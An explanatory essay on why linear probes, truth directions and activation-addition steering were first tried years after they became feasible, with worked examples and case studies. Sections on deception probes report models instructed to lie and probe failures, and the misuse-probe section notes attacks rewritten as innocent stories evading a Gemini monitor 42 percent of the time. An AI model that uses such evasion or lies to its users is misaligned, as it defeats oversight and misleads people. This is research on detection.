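# Simple alignment techniques that were cheap to try, and why they were tried late

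## What counts as a late discovery, and what could explain it

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of its recent work concerns language models, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. Some of its best-known techniques are very simple. A researcher can use a linear classifier (a linear probe) to read a property such as sentiment from a model's internal numbers, add a vector to those numbers to change the model's output (steering), or search the numbers for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Each of these takes about an afternoon on a small public model. For some of them, suitable models existed for years before the first known attempt.

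Those delays are evidence about what alignment research lacked. If it lacked working time, more people or AI agents doing the same work should speed it up, but they might not help much if it lacked ideas.

### Activations and directions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of "cat", which might become the ID number 1777 and then a vector that starts with 0.41. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the old ones, mixing in information from other tokens, so the vector for "bank" comes to depend on whether the text is about rivers or money. Finally, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers it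 computes inside the layers are its activations.

In a transformer, the design that most language models use, all the layers share one running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding its own result. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Because intermediate results are in a known place, researchers can copy or alter them with a few lines of code.

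Single numbers in the stream usually mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change what the model does, so the design doesn't reserve any particular number for a property such as sentiment. A direction, which is a fixed combination of the numbers, can still track such a property.

Here is an example with invented activations and two dimensions instead of thousands.

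| Sentence | Activation | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| The film was wonderful | (−2, 11) | 5 |
| The film was dreadful | (−10, 5) | −5 |
| The meal was wonderful | (10, −5) | 5 |
| The meal was dreadful | (2, −11) | −5 |

No cutoff on either number alone separates praise from complaints. The first number, for example, is −2 or 10 for praise and −10 or 2 for complaints. But subtracting the vector for the dreadful film from the vector for the wonderful film gives (8, 6), and the same subtraction for the meal also gives (8, 6). This vector has length 10, so the sentiment direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, 0.6).

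To read the sentiment of any sentence, multiply its activation by the direction entry by entry and add up. For the wonderful film that is −2 × 0.8 + 11 × 0.6 = 5. A sentence that played no part in finding the direction, say "The hotel was dreadful" at (−4, −3), gets −5 by the same sum. To change the sentiment, add (8, 6) to the dreadful film. The result is (−2, 11), exactly the activation of the wonderful film, and it is still a film, because what separates films from meals lies at right angles to the sentiment direction and the addition leaves it alone. Braun gives the general form. Any activation z splits into a part along the direction f and a remainder at right angles to it:

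z = z⊥ + αf, where α = z · f

Reading means computing α. Steering means changing α and leaving z⊥ as it was.

Real directions are rarely at exact right angles to each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates the problem with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), and an activation contains 2 units of cat and 5 of happy, giving (5, 4). Measuring along the cat direction gives 5 instead of 2, because happy contributes 3. Measuring with (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to "happy", gives the correct answer, 5 − 3 = 2. So the best vector for reading a property may not be the one that adds it. Overlap also matters for steering. Braun recalls that in older word vectors "programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "homemaker", because the gender direction overlapped with occupation.

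The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store properties as directions in their activations. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form from a weak one. The strong form, that every feature is a direction, is almost certainly false, since some models place the days of the week on a circle. Many examples support the weak form, that some features are directions, but Lee and colleagues object that it is hard to refute and want every such claim to specify its model, layer, feature and dataset. They also distinguish finding a property in the activations from showing that the model uses it, which requires an intervention. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that approximate linearity is enough for practical steering.

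A direction that separates true answers from false ones can also stop doing so during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction on ordinary yes-or-no questions and then replayed long conversations to the model. On questions the conversation had touched, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, true answers ended up on the "false" side of the direction. Answers to general science questions mostly did not move. A first trial is no harder to run because of this, but its success can leave open whether the direction will still work later in a conversation.

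### Measuring a delay

To call a discovery late, one needs a date on which it could have happened. The feasibility date is the first date on which the procedure, a suitable model and the tools to run it were all available, so it is the latest of three dates. The discovery lag is the time from then to the first known trial on a language model:

discovery lag = first-trial date − max(procedure known, suitable model available, tools available)

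Suppose a procedure was published in 2016, a suitable model was released in 2019, convenient software followed in 2020, and the first trial came in 2022. The lag is two years, counted from 2020, when researchers first had all three. Counting from 2016 would make it six years, and would include three years in which researchers had no suitable model to experiment on and so can't be blamed for the delay.

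The wheeled suitcase is the usual everyday example of a late invention, and it shows how easy it is to get the dates wrong. Hagley Museum and Library's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase* (2024), by a curator of patent models, rejects the popular story that nobody thought of putting wheels on luggage until the 1970s, after people had walked on the moon. American inventors were exploring wheels for heavy trunks in the first half of the nineteenth century, and in 1867 the artist Louis Ransom patented a cylindrical trunk that the traveller could roll along the ground. Rolling luggage and casters were therefore both old ideas. The light suitcase with a handle came later, entering common use around the middle of the twentieth century, when air travel spread and airlines limited weight. Nebbs, in *Why did it take until the 1970s for wheeled luggage to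 appear*, dates patent applications for wheeled suitcases to the 1940s.

On those dates the discovery lag is close to zero, although a patent application shows only that somebody had the idea and is weak evidence that anybody tried it. The long delay came afterwards. Bernard Sadow patented his wheeled suitcase in 1972, but it was top-heavy and hard to turn. The version that took over had wheels on the short side and a telescoping handle, and Robert Plath, an airline pilot, patented it in 1991. Hagley Museum and Library attributes the slow uptake to porters, luggage carts and the notion that a man should carry his own bags. Measured to 1991, the lag is about forty years, but it is a lag in adoption, and we can infer little from it about whether anyone had thought of wheels.

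The same mistake is easy to make with AI techniques. The paper usually cited may be the first success or just the first one people noticed, and there may be an earlier attempt in a neighbouring field under another name. Failed attempts often go unpublished. A measured lag is therefore an upper limit as long as an earlier trial might still be found. Of the three dates, the one for when a suitable model existed is the least certain, because a type of model can exist for years before it is good enough for the technique to work.

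### Four explanations

Researcher hours are the total working time available in a field, and attention is the share of those hours that goes to one question. They are easy to confuse because the time a question receives is their product. If a hundred people each work 2,000 hours a year, the field has 200,000 researcher hours, and if a thousandth of those go to steering, steering gets 200. Doubling either the field or the share would raise that to 400 and shorten the expected wait for a first trial by the same amount. The length of one lag is therefore not enough to tell whether too few researcher hours or too little attention caused it, though the circumstances around it sometimes are.

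One possible explanation for late discoveries is that the field had too few researcher hours. The claim, made in 2026, that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment is essentially a version of this explanation. If it is right, researchers knew about the untried experiments but put them off, so the experiments should appear in lists of future work. Lags should also shrink across all topics together as the field grows. But people who are short of time tend to run quick, promising tests before slow ones, so a shortage of hours doesn't easily explain why nobody ran an experiment that would have taken an afternoon while people with the right models spent months on other projects.

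If attention was elsewhere, we would expect to find cases where the people and the models were available but the work was on something else. The lag should end when interest shifts, perhaps after a striking result nearby, and many papers should then appear quickly without any jump in the size of the field. Lee and colleagues counted new papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found 2 in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Total research time cannot have grown two-hundredfold in three years, so it can't explain the whole increase. Part of the increase came from more papers adopting the phrase. Lee and colleagues note that Hewitt and Manning had recovered the distances in sentence parse trees with a linear probe in 2019 without using it, so the count exaggerates the shift in interest.

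A delay caused by a missing idea looks different. Somebody tries something close and fails, more effort on the same question keeps failing, and then the existing tools work once someone changes the question. The clearest case in the survey is a test of whether the activations of a small model, which learned the board game Othello from records of moves, contain the state of the board. Linear probes that sorted the pieces into black and white got 62 to 75 percent right, which looked like evidence that the model did not store the board linearly. Probes that sorted them into "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99 percent with the same model and the same kind of classifier. With ten times the hours, researchers might have found this sooner by trying more variants, but not by running the black-and-white version more carefully.

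Finally, the models may not have been good enough, in which case the feasibility date is wrong and some or all of the lag is an illusion. This is the easiest of the four explanations to test after the fact, because the technique can still be run on old models. If it fails on them and works better as models improve, the wait was reasonable. There is some reason to expect this for certain properties. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues in which a relation such as country to capital had a linear form when the pairs often appeared together in the training text, but not when they seldom did. Truth may well be harder than sentiment, but for sentiment this explanation looks weak, since the survey also lists a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019.

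### Whether simple methods should be expected to work

Chris Leong's post *Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches* (2023) disputes an older belief that progress in alignment requires genius. Leong lists advances that came from simple approaches, most of them searches for linear structure inside a network, and argues that people wrongly skip such approaches because they assume somebody would already have found them if they worked. Leong acknowledges that choosing the question, getting the details right and checking the results are still hard. The argument is limited to experimental work because, in Leong's view, the theoretical problems about idealised agents are old enough that any simple solution would already have been found.

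A list of successes cannot show how often simple methods succeed, because it leaves out the simple methods that someone tried and dropped. The argument also relies on more than one of the four explanations. Assuming that others have checked is a failure of attention. But Leong says that contrast-consistent search, a method that finds a truth direction without labels, looks natural once someone asks what properties truth has, which means the difficulty was in thinking to ask that question.

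In *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (2022), Richard Ngo argues that hard scientific problems usually need compelling insights, like those of Einstein and Darwin, and that a proposed solution without one deserves suspicion. Ngo concedes that alignment may turn out to be an engineering problem. Eric Drexler takes up this possibility in the comments. He argues that spaceflight was hard but needed no special insight, and that computers got from vacuum tubes to nanoscale chips through improvements to many components. Nathan Helm-Burger adds that gathering data is a good way to make insights easier to reach where no clear theory exists, and Ngo agrees.

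The two posts conflict less than they seem to, because Leong is writing about the next useful step and Ngo about what would finally solve the problem. A linear probe can be a late discovery without solving alignment. But the posts suggest different explanations for the delays. On Leong's view, anyone who made the effort could have run many useful trials earlier. If Ngo's view extends to small steps as well as large ones, the trials that mattered required a new way of seeing the problem, and researchers with more time would mostly have spent it on the old approach.

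Adam Shimi's objection to Ngo, also in the comments, makes this harder to settle. Shimi argues that an insight often becomes compelling only afterwards, to people who already work inside the theory it produced. Hindsight also affects the feasibility date. Researchers were adding and subtracting word vectors in 2013. The date for steering a language model can move by years, depending on whether the procedure counts as "known" from then on or only once someone thought of doing the same arithmetic in the middle of a running network.

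## Linear probes, from network diagnosis to lie detection

The linear probe's origin is the easiest to date among these techniques. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio) described it in October 2016, and the first probes for truth in a language model came more than six years later. How much of that gap counts as delay depends on what researchers were probing for in the meantime and whether the models of those years had a truth direction.

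### Fitting a probe

To fit a probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through a model and saves the activation h from one layer, often at the last token of each input. The label y is 1 if the input has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The probe turns each activation into a probability p:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Without changing the model, the researcher adjusts the vector w, which is the direction, and the number b until p is close to the label for most inputs. The researcher then measures accuracy on inputs not used in the fitting.

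Here are four sentences with invented activations.

| Sentence | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | (1, 2) |
| Rome is in Italy | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Paris is in Japan | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Rome is in Peru | 0 | (−1, −2) |

Training starts with w = (0, 0) and b = 0, so p is 0.5 for every sentence. Gradient descent, the usual fitting method, repeatedly adds (y − p)h to w and y − p to b for each sentence. In the first step, y − p is 0.5 for the true sentences and −0.5 for the false ones, so w becomes (2, 2) and b stays at 0. "Rome is in Italy" now has w · h = 2 and p = 0.88, "Paris is in Japan" has p = 0.12, and the probe classifies all four sentences correctly.

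A new sentence, "Cairo is in Peru", is at (−1, 1.5). Its score is −2 + 3 = 1, which gives p = 0.73, so the probe wrongly calls it true. This happens because the second number depends on the city as well as on truth, and Cairo raises it more than Paris or Rome did. After ten steps of fitting, w is about (3.2, 2.0) and p is 0.46, just low enough for the probe to call the sentence false. With many more steps, w turns slowly towards (1, 0), the direction unaffected by the city.

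The w from the first step is also the average activation of the true sentences minus the average of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend using this difference by itself as a probe. They found that it generalised about as well as a fully fitted probe and changed the model's output more when they used it to intervene. The example shows why that can happen. Turning "Paris is in Japan" into "Paris is in France" requires adding (2, 2), which is not a multiple of (1, 0), even though (1, 0) is the better direction for reading whether a sentence is true.

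A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. If every later layer multiplied the number a probe reads by zero, the probe would work just as well, but the number would not affect the output. To test whether a model used such information, Marks and Tegmark gave it the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true, then replaced selected activations with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Swapping the activations at the end of the statement moved the answer towards "TRUE", so later layers were using something stored there.

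### Image networks, then grammar

Alain and Bengio wanted to know what the middle layers of an image classifier contribute. They fitted a separate probe at each layer to predict the category of the image. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, a probe on the raw image was wrong 99 percent of the time. The error fell to 94 percent after the first block of layers, 77 percent after the eighth, and 31 percent after the sixteenth and last. The steady improvement across earlier layers was a surprise because training directly pushes only the final layer to make the categories linearly separable.

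Each layer computes its numbers from the previous layer's, so it can't add information about the image, only change the information's form. The raw pixels already determine whether the picture contains a lion, but no linear classifier can detect the lion from them. Alain and Bengio also used probes to diagnose a fault. They built a 128-layer network with a shortcut around the first half, and probes showed that the network trained successfully while half of it carried no useful signal.

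The procedure may be older than 2016, since Alain and Bengio cite similar work by Montavon and colleagues from 2011. In a later revision of their paper, Alain and Bengio state explicitly that the labels need not be the ones the network was trained on, and that a probe can test whether a layer contains information about any chosen factor. For future work, they suggest more image networks, recurrent networks and adversarial examples. They don't suggest probing for truth, which is unsurprising in a paper about images.

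Language researchers took up the method and probed for grammar. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) gives parts of speech and parse tree depth as typical targets, cites probing studies from 2016, 2018 and 2019, and calls probes a standard tool. These citations are too few to show how many people were using probes, but they do establish that the technique had a name, a literature and trained practitioners well before anyone probed a language model for truth.

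### The first probes for truth

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that a language model needs some internal record of whether a statement is true, because this helps it predict the next words. For example, a text that has stated that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to call this an old misconception next. They posted the paper on 26 April 2023, after contrast-consistent search had appeared in December 2022.

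Their data took little work to make. They wrote true sentences from tables of facts about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and made false ones by taking a value from another row, so that hydrogen's atomic number became 34. Adding scientific facts that ChatGPT wrote and people checked brought the total to 6,084 sentences on six topics. They trained a small neural network with three hidden layers, so not strictly a linear probe, on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71 percent on OPT-6.7b, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and 83 percent on the newer Llama-2-7b. Asking OPT-6.7b whether the sentences were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54 percent.

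The classifier did worse on sentences that OPT had written, scoring 56 to 64 percent depending on the layer. Despite the paper's title, Azaria and Mitchell tested for falsehood, not lying. A model can produce a false sentence without lying if its training data were wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that these classifiers failed on sentences containing "not". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) traced this failure through the layers of a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained linear probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes from layers 4 to 10 had a nearly perfect AUC on plain statements but an AUC of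 about 0 on negated ones, so they scored the false statement higher in almost every true-false pair.

A probe could be right about plain statements and wrong about negated ones if it relied on how closely two names are associated, because "Paris" and "France" go together whether or not there is a "not" between them. By the middle layers, a probe trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones. For arithmetic, and for statements that required counting, a usable truth direction appeared only in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the choice of layer can decide whether a truth direction looks general.

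### Hours, attention or weak models

A truth probe in 2019 would have needed a list of true and false sentences and code that people who probed for grammar already had. Azaria and Mitchell looked for a suitable set of labelled sentences and could not find one, but making one was not a large job. Researchers evidently had time for probing and used it to study other properties, which suggests that truth probes came late because researchers' attention was elsewhere. Their motive probably changed around 2022. Azaria and Mitchell begin from the problem that language models state false things fluently and with confidence, which was a less pressing worry when the models mostly produced rambling text.

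The rival explanation, that a truth probe would have failed on the older models, has some support. When Azaria and Mitchell ran the same test on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, average accuracy was 54 percent, barely above guessing. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate deceptive arguments from honest ones. Their accuracy was at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. It rose to 70 to 80 percent on models above 7 billion, and to over 90 percent on versions trained to reason. Marks and Tegmark likewise found that a general truth direction emerges as models get larger.

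Neither comparison is conclusive for GPT-2. Azaria and Mitchell used BERT's embedding of each sentence and did not search its layers as they did for OPT, and their test required transfer to a new topic, which is harder than separating true from false sentences about cities. Boxo and colleagues studied deceptive arguments, which are harder still to classify. A model also does not have to be large to encode truth linearly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a single-layer model that learned to do so after about a million training examples, long after it had memorised the facts. In its artificial training data, recognising that one statement was false helped to predict the next. This may help a small model much less when it is trained on ordinary text.

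The lag depends heavily on which model counts as suitable. If GPT-2 was good enough in 2019, the lag to Azaria and Mitchell is about four years. If the first suitable model was OPT-6.7b, released in May 2022, the lag is less than a year, or only seven months if contrast-consistent search counts as the first trial. The evidence favours the shorter figure for a truth direction that works across topics, but a shorter lag would not excuse the lack of any earlier attempt. Contrast-consistent search is the oldest study that Poulis and colleagues list in their review of early work on truth directions. If others had tried this on GPT-2 and failed, one might expect somebody to have mentioned it, although unpublished failures remain possible.

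### Deception and misuse

To catch lying, a probe has to respond to the intent to deceive, not just to a false sentence. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for this on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They gave the model the same factual sentence twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe had to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the sentence. They left out the last five tokens of each sentence, so the probe's input would include "The blue whale is the" but not the next word, "largest" or "smallest".

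Natarajan and colleagues then tested it on ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive answers. With the standard pair of instructions, the AUC averaged 0.689. It was highest, at 0.984, on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a lie, and lowest, at 0.374, on questions where the model had the right answer but was pressured to give a false one. The wording of the two instructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in performance, against less than 3 percent each for the layer and the training facts. An instruction about lying under pressure raised the lowest score to 0.697. But they picked the best instruction for each dataset after seeing the results, so 0.697 is closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect.

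Probes trained on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So in nearly every case, some direction separated deceptive answers from honest ones, and the general probe missed it. The dataset-specific probes may also pick up quirks of the data unrelated to deception. The general probe often flagged fiction as deceptive. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. It answered truthfully about the 737 MAX, but the probe marked the answer as a lie. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe partly detects whether the model is departing from its assigned role.

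*Rift* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A deception probe trained only on English lies scored an AUC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. A probe built on one family of models also worked on two others. Activations from different models aren't directly comparable, so the method describes each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference points. The controls for prompt length gave mixed results across model families and cleaner results across languages. These findings are compatible with those of Natarajan and colleagues, because the general probe seems to have failed when the reason for lying changed, and a change of language need not change that reason.

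The best documented use of probes in a product is detecting misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model. Probes suit this task because they use activations the model computes anyway. The best ones had error rates close to those of a second language model that reads every prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

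The plain linear probe was not among the best. It averages a score over every token, so it fails when the harmful request sits inside a long document. Suppose harmful tokens score 3 and harmless ones −1. A 100-token prompt with 60 harmful tokens averages 1.4, and the probe flags it. If the same 60 tokens appear in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1. One remedy is to take the highest value of a moving average, but then a long prompt is much more likely to cross the threshold by accident. Kramár and colleagues settled on a probe that passes activations through a small neural network, weights the tokens within a sliding window of ten, and takes the highest window score.

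| Detector | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

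Kramár and colleagues trained all three probes on short prompts only, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. Even the selected probe missed 42 percent of the attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. A first trial of a linear probe takes very little work, but building one that is reliable enough for millions of users is an engineering project. A late deployment is therefore much weaker evidence of neglect than a late first trial.

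### Othello-GPT and the wrong labels

In the Othello case, Li and colleagues had a suitable model and tried a linear probe, but it failed, so neither a lack of attention nor a weak model explains this delay in probing. They had trained the model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Yet their linear probes for black, white and empty squares always had at least 20 percent error, not much better than the roughly 27 percent for a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer got down to 1.7 percent. They concluded that if the model stored the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

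About 53 percent of the squares in their data were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would therefore be right about 76 percent of the time. The linear probes' accuracy was close to that, so they may have learned almost nothing about colour.

A linear probe cannot work out a piece's color from whose turn it is and whether the piece belongs to the player about to move. Let s be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The piece is black exactly when s × t = 1. Suppose the activations contain both s and t as directions. A linear probe for black would need weights u and v and a constant b such that us + vt + b is positive for black pieces and negative for white ones. The two black cases, s = t = 1 and s = t = −1, require u +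 v + b > 0 and −u − v + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The two white cases give b < 0 in the same way, so no amount of data would produce such a probe. A probe with a hidden layer can compute s × t, which is probably what the more complex probe did.

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* recounts how Nanda found the right labels. He expected models to store features as directions, and thought the original techniques were powerful enough to mislead. He began with individual neurons and noticed some were active on every other move. One of them responded to white on square D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves. This suggested that the model tracked "my colour" and "their colour", which makes sense for a model that plays both sides. Linear probes with those labels worked. He got the main results in about 20 hours, using the weights,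 data and code that Li and colleagues had released.

The direction also passed the causal test. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) added it to the residual stream to change the owner of a single piece, then counted the model's predicted moves that were wrong for the altered board. The average was 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 with the more elaborate method of Li and colleagues. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same outcome from a separate intervention.

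The delay was short, with less than a year between the two papers, and it concerns a toy model. Better models would not have shortened it, and the people involved were already looking in the right place, so the remaining explanation is that they were missing an idea. Nanda spent his 20 hours finding out why the probe had failed rather than improving it. The episode is also a reason for caution about BERT's 54 percent. A failed probe rules out only one set of labels at one place in the network, so a probe could have missed a truth direction in an older model in the same way.

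## Steering language models with difference vectors

Nanda and colleagues had to train a probe on labelled positions to find the direction they used to change a piece's owner in Othello-GPT. Activation addition, the simplest kind of steering, requires no training because it gets its direction from two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Alex Turner and a small team tried it on GPT-2 in early 2023, about four years after OpenAI released the first version of the model. It worked, so this delay, unlike the one for truth probes, can't have been due to waiting for better models.

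### The procedure

The user picks two prompts that differ in the property of interest, a layer, and a number c that sets the strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, then give six steps:

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on the first prompt and save the activations that enter the chosen layer.
3. Do the same with the second prompt.
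4. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. This gives a difference vector for each token position.
5. Run the model on the user's own prompt, up to the chosen layer.
6. Multiply the differences by c, add them to the activations at the first few positions, and let the run continue.

At each position where the user adds the difference vector, the activation h becomes h + c(h₊ − h₋), where h₊ and h₋ are the activations from the two steering prompts and c scales their difference. In GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the activation at each position is a list of 1,600 numbers. The example below uses one invented number per position and c = 5.

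| | Start marker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | | I | hate | you | because |
| Its activations | 2 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| "Love" and a space | 2 | 5 | 1 | | |
| "H" and "ate" | 2 | 1 | −2 | | |
| Difference | 0 | 4 | 3 | | |
| Difference × 5 | 0 | 20 | 15 | | |
| Activations after the addition | 2 | 23 | 11 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-2 splits "Hate" into two tokens, so "Love" needs a space after it to match. The first column cancels because every run begins with the same marker and each position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions. The addition doesn't directly change "because", the position from which the model predicts the next word. The prediction still changes, since later layers carry information from "I" and "hate" to that position. When the team instead added a wedding vector at the very end of a prompt, the most likely next words were about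 weddings but didn't fit the sentence.

Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". When Turner and colleagues added a "Love" minus "Hate" vector before layer 6, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They chose this example from thirty attempts, partly to avoid swearing, so it is better than a typical result. Their test of a vector made from "weddings" minus a space gives stronger evidence. At the best layer, more than 90 percent of the completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 percent without steering. The vector also made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings, without making it noticeably worse on other subjects.

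The team found that "Love" worked poorly unless they also subtracted "Hate". But a reader who compared the two versions blind saw little difference, preferring "Love" alone 15 times and the pair 12 times. So the subtraction may matter less than the method's name suggests, at least for this word.

At a strength of 10, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector is nearly ten times as long as the activation it is added to. GPT-2 still works, partly because each layer first rescales its input to a standard length. Adding a random vector of the same length changed the text somewhat (for example, Shrek was given female pronouns) but left it about as coherent as before. The angry tone therefore depended on the vector's direction, not just its size.

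An ordinary prompt is equivalent to an activation addition at the very first layer with a strength of 1. To test whether adding activations at a later layer does more than put extra words into the prompt, the team took the vectors that GPT-2-XL looks up for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer has processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. The text was hardly angrier than usual. Adding the difference between activations recorded at layer 20 did make it angry, so the layers before that point had contributed something that the words alone did not supply.

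### From a maze to GPT-2-XL

The technique first worked on a network that processed mazes rather than language. Langosco and colleagues had trained networks to guide a mouse through pictures of mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*.

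They ran one of these networks on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it. Subtracting the second run's activations from the first's, about halfway through the network, gave a "cheese vector" of 32,768 numbers. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. This result wasn't guaranteed, because they had computed the vector with the mouse at its starting square but used it everywhere else in the maze.

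The cheese vector was the first edit that Turner thought of, and the team tried it in January 2023 on the first network they loaded. He got the idea from work on a "truth vector", probably contrast-consistent search, which had appeared the month before. A vector from one maze usually failed in another unless the cheese was in about the same place, and adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more. Grietzer suggested that subtracting it stopped the network from detecting cheese at one location, which would explain both observations. If so, the edit affected the network's perception more than its goals.

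Turner had seen difference vectors work in only a few mazes when he wrote down a probability that they could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. He revised the forecast twice before the team published the maze results.

| Date in 2023 | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January | 60% | The cheese vector worked in a few mazes |
| 4 March | 35% | Other vectors had failed in the maze network |
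| 9 March | 65% | Further results, and related work he had come across |

A colleague objected that if the idea was good, more than one vector should work for the maze. Turner thought for five minutes, then compared a maze that had an open path to the top-right corner with the same maze without one. He gave this first attempt a 30 percent chance of working, but adding the resulting vector did draw the mouse to the corner. He could also combine it with the cheese vector.

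In a post on 31 March, Turner asked readers to forecast the results for language models. Two respondents gave 85 and 90 percent chances that at least one vector would work. They had just read the maze results and knew that the team had already run preliminary tests on GPT-2, so their forecasts are weak evidence of what people would have predicted in 2019. But they suggest that the proposal sounded reasonable once somebody had made it.

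### How late it was

OpenAI released GPT-2-small on 14 February 2019 and GPT-2-XL on 5 November 2019. Standard software already let users read and change activations. Researchers had done the same arithmetic with word vectors since 2013 and with image networks since about 2015, so if that counts as knowing the procedure, the models were the last requirement to arrive. The first trial took place by 31 March 2023, and the team published its GPT-2-XL results on 13 May. To the nearest month, the lags are:

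| Counted from | To the post of 31 March | To publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 4 years 2 months | 4 years 3 months |
| GPT-2-XL | 3 years 5 months | 3 years 6 months |

The GPT-2-XL figures are safer to rely on, because the team got its main results on that model. Subramani and colleagues had steered GPT-2-small in 2022 with vectors found by gradient descent, so the lags in the table apply only to plain subtraction.

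If nobody knew the procedure until Turner subtracted the activations of a running network in January 2023, the lag is less than three months. Either way, the team worked quickly once they had the idea, even though they were busy with the maze. A shortage of researchers' time therefore doesn't explain the timing well, although someone else may have had the idea earlier and never found time to try it.

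Turner and his colleagues describe running quick experiments before reading the literature, and this habit may have helped. Their first attempt on the maze needed only a network that someone else had trained. A more careful group might have spent its first weeks surveying earlier work, though it might also have found the idea in the image papers.

### What a vector and a paper cost

Once the code existed, the team spent a few minutes on each successful vector. Gavin Leech, one of the paper's six original authors, recorded 190 hours of work on it, or nearly five working weeks. If the other five each spent as long, which is only a guess, the total would be more than 1,100 hours.

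Most of that time must have gone into testing rather than arithmetic. Turner and colleagues tested the wedding vector on sentences from 300,000 documents, tried it at different layers, and checked whether steering damaged the model's factual knowledge. They also measured toxicity and sentiment, and repeated experiments on newer models as they came out. Computing one vector took little of the work behind the whole discovery, but nobody had done even that easy part before.

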